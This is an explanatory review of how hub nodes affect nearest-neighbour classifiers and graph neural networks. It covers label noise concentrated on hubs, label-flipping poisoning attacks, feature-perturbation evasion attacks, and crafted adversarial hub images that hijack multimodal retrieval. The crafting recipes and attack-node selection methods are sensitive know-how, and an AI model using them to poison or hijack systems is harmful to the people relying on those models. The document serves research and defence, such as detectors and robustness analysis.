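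To test whether bad hubs cause errors, Radovanović and colleagues gave each neighbour's vote the weight exp(−h), where h is the number of standard deviations by which its bad occurrences exceed the average. A neighbour two standard deviations above the average then has 0.14 of a vote. Accuracy improved on the six data sets for which they show results. This is good evidence that bad hubs reduce accuracy, but it doesn't show what share of all errors they cause. *Hubness-aware kNN Classification of High-dimensional Data in Presence of Label Noise*, by Tomašev and Buza, cites a study of time series that traced a surprising number of nearest-neighbour errors to hubs, but gives no figure.

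Removing bad hubs can reduce a classifier's accuracy. Radovanović and colleagues tested this with support vector machines, which learn a boundary between the classes, and found that accuracy fell more when they removed the points with the most bad occurrences than when they removed points at random. Bad hubs often lie close to the boundary and help to locate it.

### When the hub's label is wrong

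With k = 1, a wrong label on a training point x changes the prediction for exactly those points that have x as their nearest neighbour. With a larger k, it changes one vote in each of the N_k(x) decisions where x is among the k nearest neighbours, and this affects the prediction only where the vote was close.

Tomašev and Buza compared two kinds of label noise. In one, every training label has the same chance of being wrong. In the other, the chance is proportional to N_k(x), as if an attacker preferred influential points. At the same overall rate of wrong labels, the second kind led to significantly more classification errors.

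A short calculation shows how large the difference can be. If a fraction η of the labels is wrong at random, a fraction η of all votes is wrong on average. If the chance of an error is η N_k(x)/k, hubs are both more likely to be wrong and more often consulted, and the fraction of wrong votes is

η (1 + σ²/k²),

where σ is the standard deviation of N_k. (This holds as long as no point's chance of error would exceed 1.) The extra term has the same origin as the friendship paradox. For k = 5 and σ = 10, the fraction is five times η, so 5% wrong labels produce 25% wrong votes. If the five votes were independent and all correct without the noise, a majority would be wrong 0.12% of the time under uniform noise and about 10% of the time when the noise favours hubs.

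One remedy is to ignore the hub's own label. Tomašev and Buza studied classifiers in which each neighbour votes according to the classes of the training points that had it as a neighbour. If a hub was a neighbour of 60 training points and 54 of them belong to class A, it gives 0.9 of its vote to A. This suits hubs especially well, because a few wrong labels among so many points make little difference. Two classifiers of this kind withstood high levels of both types of noise. A point that has rarely been a neighbour has too few of these labels to set its vote reliably, but it also has little influence.

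Hubs are useful when their labels are right. Radovanović and colleagues ran label propagation on a similarity graph with between 1% and 10% of the points labelled. When labels were scarce, labelling the points with the highest N₅ generally produced better accuracy than labelling random points, and labelling those with the lowest N₅ was much worse. A label on a hub of the nearest-neighbour graph therefore seems to have more influence, which suggests that an error there would also do more harm. Liu and colleagues' ranking by degree may have failed partly because it measured total similarity instead of the number of nearest-neighbour lists that a point appears on. None of these studies compared the two rankings on the same flipped labels.

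### Crafted hubs in search

Search systems often work like a nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 1, except that they return the neighbour itself instead of its label. A neural network called an encoder turns each image, caption or sound into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the system returns the stored item whose embedding is closest to the query's. If an attacker can add one item whose embedding is close to those of nearly all queries, that item becomes a hub without any wrong label.

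Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) built such items in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*. They averaged the embeddings of 100 random queries, then adjusted the pixels of an ordinary image in 1,000 small steps to move its embedding towards that average. They limited each pixel's change to 16 of its 255 brightness levels, so the image still looked much the same to a person. The attacker needed to know the encoder but not the stored items.

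The main test used 25,000 captions as queries to search 5,000 images, with the encoder ImageBind, which handles images, text and sound. A single crafted image was the top result for more than 21,000 captions, while the strongest natural hub was the top result for only 102. The correct image came first for 48.4% of captions before the attack and 10.9% after it. The correct image still appeared in the top ten almost as often (79.8%, down from 81.0%), because one crafted item takes up only one place in each list. With three other encoders, the crafted image came first for 62.0% to 97.6% of captions.

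The attack works well because embeddings of images and text lie in different regions of the space. In ImageBind, the similarity between an image and its own caption averages only 0.311, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The crafted image's similarity averaged 0.392 across all captions, so it was closer to a typical caption than the correct image was. Image-to-image search is harder to attack because image embeddings are more similar to each other. In that setting, the crafted image was the top result for only 5.5% of queries, though it was in the top ten for 87.7%.

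An attacker can also target a single subject. Zhang and colleagues grouped the captions into 1,000 clusters by meaning and built a hub for a cluster from the captions in it. These hubs ranked first for all the captions in their own cluster and for 8.6% of unrelated ones. Hubs aimed at captions containing a particular word ranked first for 28.6% of those captions and only 0.2% of others.

One existing defence runs a large sample of typical queries and lowers the scores of items that are close to too many of them. It reduced the universal hub's share of top results from 85.1% to zero. Hubs aimed at a cluster still came first for 95.3% of their target queries, because few of the sample queries concerned that cluster's subject.

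Attackers who do not know the encoder can build the hub using similar public encoders. When these included a close relative of the target, the hub was the top result for about 76% of captions, but the share fell below 0.3% for the two target encoders without a close relative. Zhang and colleagues also attacked an image search application built by Pinecone, a company that sells databases for embeddings. The crafted image came first for 7.5% of queries and appeared in the top five for 31.7%.

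*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) scans an existing collection for such items by combining several signs of a crafted hub, including an unusually high number of retrievals, retrieval by queries from many unrelated clusters, and a rank that stays high when the queries change slightly. It also checks within individual subjects, which addresses the weakness that Zhang and colleagues found. In tests on two image collections and one of financial questions, it found 90% of the crafted hubs when it could flag 0.2% of items (2,000 in a collection of a million), and all of them at 0.4%. The test hubs came from known methods of attack, so hubs designed to avoid these signs may be harder to catch.

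## What does a mislabelled hub do to a graph neural network?

In label propagation, a hub's wrong label enters other nodes' scores directly, whereas in a GNN it can change other nodes' predictions only by changing the weight matrices during training. The hub's neighbours still receive its correct features, but all nodes share the matrices, so the error can also affect nodes that have no path to the hub.

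### How far one label moves the weights

Take a one-layer GCN without ReLU. For node i, it first combines the features of the neighbours,

gᵢ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼ xⱼ,

and then multiplies by W to get a score for each class. A final step turns the scores into a list of probabilities, pᵢ. Let yᵢ be the label, written as a list with a 1 for the labelled class and zeros elsewhere. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the labelled class, and its gradient with respect to W is

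(pᵢ − yᵢ) gᵢᵀ.

The first factor is the model's error at node i, and the second is the node's combined features. A training step moves W against this gradient, so a label changes the weights more when the error or the combined features are large.

Suppose every neighbour of i has degree d, and their features average x̄. Under symmetric normalisation, each of the dᵢ neighbours has weight 1/√(dᵢd), so

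gᵢ = √(dᵢ/d) x̄.

The factor is √25 = 5 for a hub with 100 links whose neighbours have 4 links each, and 1 for a node with 4 links whose neighbours also have 4. With the same error at both nodes, the hub's label moves the model's weights five times as far. Under mean normalisation, each neighbour's weight is 1/dᵢ, so gᵢ equals x̄ whatever the degree, and the hub's label moves the model's weights no further than any other node's label.

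Under symmetric normalisation, the factor of 5 is also the hub's one-layer influence score. Under mean normalisation, a hub's features can have an outsized effect on other nodes, as in the star graph, but its label does not have an outsized effect.

The gradient can also be written neighbour by neighbour, as

Σⱼ cᵢⱼ (pᵢ − yᵢ) xⱼᵀ.

Each term is the contribution a classifier that ignores links would get from neighbour j if j had node i's error, multiplied by cᵢⱼ. The hub's wrong label therefore acts like 100 low-weight wrong labels on its neighbours. Each has a weight of 0.05 under symmetric normalisation (5 in total) and 0.01 under mean normalisation (1 in total).

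Liu, Huang and Yi (2022), in *Adversarial Label Poisoning Attack on Graph Neural Networks via Label Propagation*, base an attack on a general version of this idea for decoupled GCNs, which keep the averaging over neighbours separate from the neural network. Dong and colleagues had proved that training such a model is equivalent to spreading the known labels along the links and then training an ordinary network on the result. The weights on the spread labels change during training. So in these models a wrong label travels along links during training, although it never becomes part of a node's score.

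The formula also indicates which predictions suffer most. One training step with step size η changes the class scores of another node v by

−η (pᵢ − yᵢ)(gᵢ · gᵥ),

so the change is largest where v's combined features resemble the hub's. The hub's neighbours are likely to be among these nodes, since linked nodes often share a class and some of their neighbours. Experiments agree that the harm is partly local. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *NoisyGL*, ran the first broad benchmark of label noise in GNNs, with 17 training methods on eight graphs. With 30% of training labels wrong, they compared unlabelled nodes that had a correctly labelled neighbour, a wrongly labelled neighbour or no labelled neighbour. They concluded that the harm can spread along links, especially in sparse graphs. Their noise did not depend on degree, so the benchmark gives no measure of what hubs contribute.

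### Why a hub's wrong label stays influential

The error factor further widens the gap between hubs and other nodes. Consider a model with two classes, A and B, and a single weight w. Ordinary nodes have a combined feature gᵢ of +1 if they belong to A and −1 if they belong to B, and a hub in class A has +5. The probability of class A for node i is 1/(1 + e^(−wgᵢ)). When w reaches 2, the gradient sizes are as follows.

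| Node | Correct label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary node | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Hub | 0.0002 | 5.0 |

A correctly labelled hub has almost no effect by this stage, because the model already gives its true class a probability close to 1. If the label is wrong, that same prediction makes the error almost as large as possible, and the mislabelled hub has about 40 times the gradient of a correctly labelled ordinary node.

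Training lowers w until the gradients balance. With 20 correctly labelled ordinary nodes and one mislabelled ordinary node, the trained model gives the correct class a probability of 95% at ordinary nodes. If the mislabelled node is the hub, the probability is 75%, so every prediction is still correct but with a smaller margin. The wrong hub label cancels five correct labels in this model, so it would reverse the predictions only if there were fewer than five correctly labelled ordinary nodes.

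A real model has many features and can often fit a wrong label without changing its other predictions much. If a paper has only two neighbours, their few unusual words may be enough to tell it apart from the rest of its class. Averaging over 100 neighbours nearly removes such words and leaves features close to the class average, so the model cannot fit a hub's wrong label without shifting its predictions for the whole class. This should make mislabelled hubs somewhat more harmful than other mislabelled nodes even under mean normalisation, where hubs' combined features are no larger.

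A simplified GCN allows an exact answer for the end of training. In *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs* (Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024), the simplified model has two layers, no ReLU and a squared-error loss with a penalty λ on large weights. Let Gₗ and Gᵤ hold the combined features of the labelled and unlabelled nodes, and let H hold the labels. The trained model's scores for the unlabelled nodes are

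QH, with Q = Gᵤ(GₗᵀGₗ + λI)⁻¹Gₗᵀ.

Like the matrix K in label propagation, Q has one column per label, which lists that label's weight in every prediction. If the combined feature vectors of two labelled nodes point in the same direction and one is five times as long, that node's column is also five times as large. The hub's advantage under symmetric normalisation therefore persists in the trained model, at least in this linear case.

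### Equal numbers of flips on hubs and on random nodes

The direct test is to flip the same number of labels on hubs and on other nodes, retrain, and compare. Lingam and colleagues did this to get baselines for their own attacks. One baseline picks labelled nodes at random, and the other picks the labelled nodes with the highest degrees. Both replace each picked node's label with a random wrong one. The table gives the retrained model's accuracy on three citation graphs. The last column shows its accuracy when one of their attacks used the matrix Q to choose the flips.

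| Graph | Labels flipped | Random nodes | Highest-degree nodes | Chosen by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML | 5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 66.8% |
| Cora ML | 10% | 78.8% | 77.0% | 60.8% |
| Cora ML | 15% | 76.2% | 74.3% | 53.9% |
| Cora ML | 20% | 74.2% | 70.4% | 49.1% |
| CoraFull | 5% | 57.0% | 55.7% | 56.0% |
| CoraFull | 10% | 55.2% | 54.0% | 50.2% |
| CoraFull | 20% | 53.6% | 51.5% | 38.1% |
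| CoraFull | 30% | 51.3% | 48.6% | 27.9% |
| OGBN-ArXiv | 1% | 67.1% | 66.6% | 64.3% |
| OGBN-ArXiv | 3% | 67.1% | 66.4% | 62.2% |
| OGBN-ArXiv | 5% | 66.9% | 66.1% | 48.2% |

Flipping the labels of the highest-degree nodes did more damage than flipping random ones in every row, but the difference ranged from 0.05 to 3.8 percentage points. On Cora ML, raising the share of flipped labels from 5% to 20% caused a loss of 5.8 points for random nodes and 9.6 for high-degree nodes, so a flip on a high-degree node did about 1.6 times the damage. On CoraFull, the ratio was about 1.25 when the share rose from 5% to 30%.

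These ratios are well below five, partly because most of the nodes in the test were not hubs. Cora ML had 140 training labels, so a 20% budget covers the 28 labelled nodes with the most links, and few of those can have close to 100 links. In the power-law graph with exponent 2.5, the average square root of the degree is only 1.7 times as high among the top fifth of nodes by degree as among all nodes, so a ratio of 1.6 is about what the derivation predicts for such a group.

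The smallest budget on Cora ML fits the derivation less well. It covers the seven labelled nodes with the highest degrees, where the effect of degree should be strongest, yet flipping their labels and flipping random ones gave accuracies only 0.05 points apart. With ten random splits and a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, the experiment could have missed an extra loss of about a point. OGBN-ArXiv has 90,941 training labels, so even its 1% budget covers about 900 nodes that really are hubs. Flipping their labels lowered accuracy by 0.6 points more than flipping random ones. But random errors have little effect with so many labels. Raising their share from 1% to 5% lowered accuracy by 0.24 points.

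Degree was still a useful guide when the attacker could flip few labels and the dataset had many classes. On CoraFull, which has 70 classes, flipping the labels of the 5% of nodes with the highest degree lowered accuracy slightly more than any of the more sophisticated attacks did, though the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. When the attacker could flip more labels, the sophisticated attacks lowered accuracy by up to 21 points more than flipping the labels of high-degree nodes did on CoraFull and OGBN-ArXiv, and by 13 to 21 points more on Cora ML.

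The Cora ML figures come from a set-up that is lenient for the attacker. Lingam and colleagues consider it flawed but included it for comparison with older work. The model gets 500 correct validation labels and is not retuned after the attack. The test measured accuracy only over the whole test set, so it doesn't show whether the hubs' neighbours lost more accuracy than other nodes. It also used a GCN without varying the normalisation. Flipping a few labels on true hubs and the same number on ordinary nodes, under both kinds of normalisation, would test the factor of five directly, but nobody seems to have done this.

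### Noise that depends on a node's degree

Labelling errors may also concentrate on hubs without an attacker. Kumar and Hemachandra (2025), in *EDN*, give the example of an online forum where users rate each other as helpful or unhelpful. A single misunderstanding between two helpful users could give both the wrong label, and users with many contacts have more chances for one. In their model, each link is noisy with probability ρ, and a node's label depends on how many of its links are noisy. They consider three rules:

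- Under majority vote, the label changes if at least half of the node's links are noisy.
- Under veto, one noisy link is enough, so the probability of a change is 1 − (1 − ρ)^k for a node with k links.
- Under sequential flipping, each noisy link changes the label in turn, and a later change can restore the original.

With ρ = 5% and seven classes, the formulas give the following chances of a wrong label.

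| Links | Majority vote | Veto | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.006% | 40% | 39% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 99% | 86% |

Veto and sequential flipping thus concentrate the errors on hubs, while majority vote makes them rarer there. Kumar and Hemachandra chose a separate ρ for each rule and graph so that the expected overall share of wrong labels was the same. They trained five GNN architectures and eight methods designed to resist label noise on Citeseer, Cora and a graph of Amazon products, ten times each, with overall noise from 5% to 50%. They compared the results with those under uniform noise, in which every node has the same chance of a wrong label and every wrong class is equally likely. These are the GCN's accuracies.

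| Graph | Wrong labels | Uniform noise | Majority vote | Veto | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 25% | 65.6% | 65.3% | 61.6% | 61.8% |
| Citeseer | 45% | 52.5% | 52.3% | 43.9% | 45.6% |
| Cora | 25% | 76.5% | 77.5% | 74.5% | 74.7% |
| Cora | 45% | 62.3% | 63.2% | 57.1% | 58.1% |

Veto and sequential flipping did more damage than uniform noise, while majority vote did about as much as uniform noise. Most other models showed a similar pattern. Across the 15 combinations of architecture and graph, veto noise was worse than uniform noise in 12 cases at the 25% level and in 14 at the 45% level. The median extra loss was 2.1 points at 25% and 4.3 at 45%. One exception was a graph transformer on Cora, which did 1.9 points better under veto noise at 25%. At high noise levels, most of the eight noise-resistant methods also lost more accuracy under veto and sequential noise than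 under uniform noise.

The differences between architectures give some support to the derivation. The GCN, which uses symmetric normalisation, was more sensitive to veto noise than GraphSAGE or the graph attention network on every graph. At 45% noise, the extra loss from veto noise on Citeseer, Cora and the Amazon graph was 8.6, 5.2 and 6.5 points for the GCN. It was 6.7, 4.1 and 4.5 points for GraphSAGE, which in its usual form takes a plain average over neighbours, and 4.3, 2.0 and 1.2 points for the graph attention network. If the normalisation factor were the only cause, the other two should show no extra loss, so some other mechanism must contribute. The difficulty of fitting a hub's wrong label is one candidate.

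Another cause of the extra loss is specific to this kind of noise. A noisy link tends to change the labels at both of its ends, so errors cluster in the same neighbourhood. Nearby correct labels are then less likely to make up for them than under uniform noise, which has no such clustering. The extra loss therefore reflects both the degrees of the mislabelled nodes and the clustering of their errors, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. At 5% noise on Citeseer, the GCN lost 1.3 to 1.7 points more under all three rules, including the one that spares hubs, than under uniform noise, so degree does not explain the difference at that noise level.

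### Flipped hub labels in locally private networks

*Adversarial Attacks on Locally Private Graph Neural Networks* (Varun, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports what at first appears to be the largest effect of mislabelled hubs. In a locally private GNN, each person's device adds random noise to their features and label before sending them to the server that trains the model, so the server never sees the true data. Before the noise is added, Varun and colleagues flipped the labels of the highest-degree nodes to random wrong classes, changing up to half of all labels in Cora, PubMed and two social networks, Facebook and LastFM.

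Accuracy fell almost in proportion to the share of flipped labels. For a GCN on Cora with the most feature smoothing, accuracy was 70.2% with 10% of labels flipped, 53.6% with 30% and 39.7% with 50%. Accuracy fell in the same way on the other three graphs, and the researchers concluded that label flipping succeeds against locally private GNNs. They did not flip an equal number of labels on random nodes, so we cannot tell from the results whether targeting hubs made any difference. Half of all nodes is also a much larger group than the hubs.

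There is a more basic problem with the numbers. Varun and colleagues flipped labels across the whole graph and do not say that the test labels stayed correct. If the test labels were flipped too, accuracy would fall even if the model's predictions were unchanged, because the correct predictions for flipped nodes would now count as errors. If a model has accuracy a, a share s of the test labels is wrong and there are C classes, the measured accuracy would be

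a(1 − s) + (1 − a)s/(C − 1),

where the last term covers wrong predictions that happen to match the flipped label. For a, the table below uses the average accuracy of the same model when the researchers attacked it by adding nodes, which had little effect.

| Graph | Labels flipped | Reported accuracy | Accuracy from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10% | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| Cora | 30% | 53.6% | 56.3% |
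| Cora | 50% | 39.7% | 41.2% |
| PubMed | 10% | 74.0% | 73.7% |
| PubMed | 30% | 59.6% | 59.4% |
| PubMed | 50% | 45.1% | 45.2% |

On PubMed, the reported accuracy is within 0.3 points of what the formula gives throughout. On Cora, it is 1 to 3 points lower, so the wrong labels may have done some damage there. Most of the reported fall therefore probably comes from how the researchers scored the predictions, and the wrong labels on high-degree nodes probably did little harm. A test with correct test labels and a random-flip control would settle this.

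The node-adding attack also targeted hubs. Each new node had random features, a random label and one link to one of the highest-degree nodes. Varun and colleagues expected the hubs to pass this noise on to their many neighbours. But the GCN's accuracy on Cora was 79.0% when they added half as many nodes as the graph already had, and 78.4% when they added a tenth as many. This is probably because each hub gained only one random neighbour, which makes up about 1% of the average at a node with 100 links. The researchers also suggest that the privacy noise had already misled the model so much that a little more made no difference.

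### Which wrong labels do the most harm

In most of these experiments, which wrong class a node is labelled with matters more than the node's degree. Wang and colleagues found that the most harmful kind of label noise was pair noise, in which all mislabelled nodes of a class get the same wrong label. The effects of these errors on the weights add up, whereas uniform noise spreads the errors over all the other classes, so their effects partly cancel.

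Lingam and colleagues proved that when a fixed share of labels is flipped at random, an ideal classifier trained on them is least accurate if each class can be mislabelled as only one other class. Accordingly, their strongest attack flips labels between just two classes. An attack that could use any class did better against their simplified model but worse on the GNN that the defender trained and tuned.

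In *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared more realistic errors in BeGIN, a benchmark of ten graphs. They asked a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to label nodes from their text. It mistakenly put the book *Islam: A Concise Introduction* under the Middle East instead of world history, for example. They then generated five other kinds of noise with the same share of wrong labels as GPT-4o-mini produced. The table gives the accuracy of GraphSAGE on Cora ML, where 30.6% of labels were wrong, and on a graph of Wikipedia articles about computer science, where 30.9% were.

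| Source of the wrong labels | Cora ML | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| None (correct labels) | 87.0% | 78.4% |
| Neighbours' classes | 80.2% | 74.7% |
| Features close to another class | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| A trained GNN's uncertainty | 76.7% | 74.1% |
| Uniform noise | 73.6% | 70.0% |
| Language model | 70.3% | 65.1% |
| Pair noise | 66.5% | 66.2% |

None of these kinds of noise depends on degree. The mildest on both graphs mainly affects nodes whose neighbours belong to other classes, and gives them one of those classes. *How Does Label Noise Affect the Learning Curves of Graph Neural Networks?* (Markov, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Delft, found something similar on Cora and PubMed. Markov trained ChebNet, a forerunner of the GCN that combines features over longer distances in each layer, on between 5 and 1,280 labels, with 20 runs per condition. This neighbour-based noise was never much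 worse than uniform noise and often milder. With 40 labels on PubMed and 30% of them wrong, macro-F1, a measure of accuracy averaged over the classes, was 0.54 for neighbour-based noise and 0.47 for uniform noise, compared with 0.62 for correct labels.

Markov suggests that the mixed neighbourhood has already blurred these nodes' representations, so a wrong label adds little. The gradient formula gives a similar result for hubs. If a hub's neighbours come from two classes with opposite features, those features partly cancel in the average. With 60 of 100 neighbours from the hub's own class, the factor of 5 shrinks to 5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 1, so the hub's label moves the weights no further than the label of an ordinary node whose neighbours all share its class. A mislabelled survey cited across many fields may therefore do less harm than a mislabelled classic in a single field.

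In Markov's tests, the most harmful noise mislabelled nodes whose features were far from their class average, giving them the label of the nearest other class. With 40 labels on Cora, half of them wrong, this noise cut the macro-F1 score from 0.55 to 0.12, while uniform noise cut it to 0.28. At 640 labels the scores were 0.57 with this noise and 0.61 with uniform noise, so the choice of nodes mattered much less with more labels.

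In Markov's thesis, the macro-F1 gap between models trained on correct and on noisy labels shrank as labels were added under uniform noise. With 30% of labels wrong, the gap fell from 0.107 with 40 labels to 0.094 with 640 on Cora, and from 0.148 with 40 labels to 0.058 with 1,280 on PubMed. Markov's main conclusion is that the gap widens with more labels, but for uniform noise this appears in cross-entropy, which also reflects how confident the model is, and not in macro-F1. For correct predictions, more labels dilute the errors, so any one mislabelled hub should matter less.

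An attacker can do much better than any of these patterns by choosing the flips individually. *Adversarial label-flipping attack and defense for graph neural networks* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first such attack on GNNs, which uses a linear version of the GCN to estimate how each flip would change the trained model. Lingam and colleagues found that earlier tests had made such attacks look stronger than they were, mainly because the defender had equal numbers of labels per class and did not tune the model. Correcting this and four other flaws made the attack by Zhang, Hu and colleagues about 9 points weaker on Cora ML. The attack by Liu, Huang and Yi, which chooses labels through label propagation, did no better than random flips at budgets of 5% and 15% once the defender tuned the GCN.

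When labels are scarce, flipping a single well-chosen label can greatly reduce a graph neural network's accuracy. Lingam and colleagues tried every possible flip in a sample of 93 papers from Cora ML with 19 training labels. The worst flip cut the GCN's average accuracy from 81% to 64%. They do not report that node's degree, so it could be a hub or a paper that is the only good example of its class.

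More flips do not always do more damage, however. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) studied very wide networks, whose training results can be calculated mathematically. This let them prove whether any set of flips within a given budget would change a prediction, rather than test particular attacks. Robustness levelled off at intermediate budgets in all the graphs and architectures they studied. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) describes deliberately chosen flips as underexplored and notes that most work on wrong labels assumes random errors.

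The attacker may not need to know which nodes are hubs. Lingam and colleagues tested a version of their attack that used the features of the papers in Cora ML but not the citations. It built a substitute graph by linking each paper to the 20 papers with the most similar features, then used that graph to choose which labels to flip. With 20% of labels flipped, the GCN's accuracy fell to 63.2%, compared with 55.6% when the attack used the real links. The attack by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, which used all the real links, lowered accuracy to 63.5%.

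## What happens when an attacker changes a hub's features?

Altered features, unlike wrong labels, can mislead a GNN that is already trained, because the model uses features every time it computes a prediction. If someone takes over a popular account and rewrites its profile, the predictions for all the accounts linked to it can change. Most experiments on altered features therefore study evasion attacks, which are made after training, and in the best-known ones the attacker can't modify the hubs.

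### An attack that leaves the celebrities alone

Ma and colleagues introduced this restriction in 2020. They argued that an attacker on a social network usually controls a few bot accounts and would struggle to hack a celebrity's. In their setup, the attacker sees the graph but not the model's parameters or predictions, and can change the features of 1% of the nodes, which is 27 papers in Cora. The attacker can't choose from the 10% of nodes with the most links, or from the top 30% in a stricter version.

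The rule protects far more than celebrities. In the power-law example with exponent 2.5, the top 10% begins at about five links.

The attacker first chooses the nodes and then changes their features. Ma and colleagues studied how to choose the nodes and always changed the features in the same way. They picked the 2% of features that matter most to the model (28 words in Cora) and added either 1 or −1 to each one at every chosen node. Subtracting 1 from a feature that records whether a word occurs can give a negative number, which no real text could produce.

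The attacks average the model's gradients over all nodes to find the important features and the right signs, so only the choice of nodes is made without knowledge of the model. The gradients were meant to stand in for ordinary knowledge of the task, such as which words suggest genetics. The attacks were also tested on two synthetic graphs, where the attacker knew a few important features and nothing about the trained model. Even when the attacker could not change the top 10% of nodes, the best attack cut a GCN's accuracy from 83.6% to 74.0% on one graph and from 85.2% to 77.5% on the other.

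### Why the loss rises while the errors level off

Attacking the nodes with the highest influence scores raises the loss a lot but adds few wrong predictions. On Citeseer, the loss rose almost linearly as the noise grew stronger, while accuracy soon stopped falling.

Altering the nodes with the highest influence scores can raise the loss the most without causing the most errors, because the loss keeps rising as a prediction gets worse, while an error counts only once. Suppose nodes A and B each link to the same 50 nodes, and node C links to 20 others. Each of these 70 nodes gives every neighbour a weight of 1/5, so A and B have influence scores of about 10 and C has a score of about 4. One altered neighbour is enough to make a node's prediction wrong. An attacker who alters the two highest-scoring nodes picks A and B, which causes only 50 errors because both affect the same predictions. Altering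 A and C would cause 70 errors but raise the loss by less.

Ma and colleagues therefore corrected the ranking with a greedy procedure, which chooses one node at a time:

1. For every node in the graph, list the 30 nodes where a four-step random walk from it is most likely to end.
2. Score each permitted node by the number of lists it appears on.
3. Choose the node with the highest score, delete every list that contains it, and remove its direct neighbours from the candidates.
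4. Count again, and repeat until 1% of the nodes have been chosen.

In the example, choosing A deletes the lists of its 50 neighbours, so B loses nearly all its score and C comes next.

A greedy procedure is provably close to the best possible when a node adds no more errors if chosen later than if chosen earlier. Ma and colleagues proved that this condition nearly holds if the noise is strong enough, but their proof needs a demanding assumption, so the evidence for the method is mainly experimental. The proof assumes that if a group of altered nodes can mislead some set of predictions, more than r/(r+1) of those predictions can each be misled by a single member of the group, where r is the number of nodes the attacker may alter. For Cora, r is 27, so the share must exceed 96%.

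### Results on the citation graphs

Ma and colleagues attacked a two-layer GCN and a seven-layer jumping-knowledge network, which can use the output of every layer. The table gives accuracy on Cora, averaged over 40 random splits with 60% of the nodes used for training. Betweenness measures how often a node lies on the shortest path between two others.

| How the attacker chose the nodes | GCN, top 10% off limits | Seven layers, top 10% off limits | GCN, top 30% off limits | Seven layers, top 30% off limits |
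|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.6% | 86.2% | 85.6% | 86.2% |
| Random | 81.3% | 68.8% | 82.6% | 70.7% |
| Highest degree | 78.2% | 60.7% | 80.7% | 64.9% |
| Betweenness | 79.7% | 60.5% | 81.8% | 64.1% |
| PageRank | 79.4% | 71.6% | 82.6% | 79.6% |
| Influence score | 79.5% | 71.2% | 82.8% | 79.3% |
| Greedy correction | 78.5% | 52.7% | 80.7% | 59.1% |

Because the attacker alters 1% of the nodes, each point of lost accuracy means roughly one extra error per altered node. When the attacker could not alter the best-connected 10% of papers, each randomly chosen paper caused about 4 errors in the GCN, and each paper chosen by degree from the rest caused about 7. In the seven-layer network, random papers caused about 17 errors each, papers chosen by degree 26, and papers chosen by the greedy method 34. The deeper network is more vulnerable because altered features can spread across seven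 links instead of two. For the GCN, the greedy method was no better than choosing by degree on Cora, but on Citeseer it cut accuracy to 65.1%, compared with 67.5% for degree.

PageRank and the influence score did worse than random choice against the seven-layer network. Overlapping neighbourhoods are part of the reason, and another may be that the scores can favour papers in small fragments of the graph. For long walks, a node's influence score is its degree divided by the mean degree of its connected piece of the graph. Of Cora's 2,708 papers, 2,485 form one connected piece, and the rest are in small fragments. If a fragment has one paper linked to four others that have no other links, the degrees with self-loops are 5 and 2, the mean is 2.6, and the central paper scores 1.9. A paper with six links in the main piece, where the mean is about 5, scores only 1.4.

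The paper in the fragment therefore ranks higher, although altering it can cause at most five errors in a network of any depth. Altering the other paper can affect every paper within seven links. Barring hubs makes the problem worse because it removes the nodes in the main piece that would have outranked the fragments. This is consistent with PageRank doing much worse than random choice at the 30% limit, and with the good results for betweenness, which is low in a small fragment.

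The attacks did less damage under the stricter limit, which put the best-connected 30% of papers out of the attacker's reach. The GCN lost 4.9 points instead of 7.4 when the attacker chose papers by degree, and the seven-layer network lost 27.1 points instead of 33.5 under the greedy method. Changing the features of 27 fairly ordinary papers still did most of the damage, so protecting hubs alone would not stop this attack.

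A graph attention network was more fragile than the GCN. When the attacker could not alter the top 10% of nodes by degree, the network's accuracy on Cora fell from 87.8% to 72.9% if the altered nodes were chosen at random, 66.5% if they were the highest-degree nodes still permitted, and 58.1% if the greedy method chose them. One likely reason is that altering a node's features also changes its attention weight in its neighbours' updates.

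### When is a hub's influence enough to cause an error?

Ma and Mei returned to the problem with a new co-author. Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, replaced the greedy rules of thumb with an explicit condition for an error. Let S be the set of altered nodes. Under the random-walk approximation, the prediction for node j becomes wrong when

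Σ_{i in S} (M^L)ⱼᵢ > θⱼ,

where the left side is the share of j's walk weight that comes from altered nodes. The threshold θⱼ is j's margin divided by the amount the noise would move that margin if all of j's input came from altered nodes. If the margin is 2 and the noise could move it by 10, the prediction becomes wrong once altered nodes supply more than 20% of the weight.

This resembles influence maximisation, a well-known problem about social networks in which a company wants to give a product to a few people so that as many others as possible adopt it. Each person adopts it once enough of their contacts have. In the attack, only the altered nodes influence the predictions, since a misled node doesn't go on to mislead others.

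The thresholds show when an attacker gains more by altering a hub than an ordinary node. In a one-layer model with self-loops, where all neighbours have 4 links, an ordinary node with 4 links has a weight of 0.2 at each neighbour under either mean or symmetric normalisation. A hub with 100 links also has a weight of 0.2 under mean normalisation, but 0.045 under symmetric normalisation. The table shows how many neighbours' predictions become wrong when the attacker alters either the hub or the ordinary node.

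| Noise | Threshold at each neighbour | Ordinary node | Hub, mean normalisation | Hub, symmetric normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.03 | 4 | 100 | 100 |
| Moderate | 0.10 | 4 | 100 | 0 |
| Weak | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

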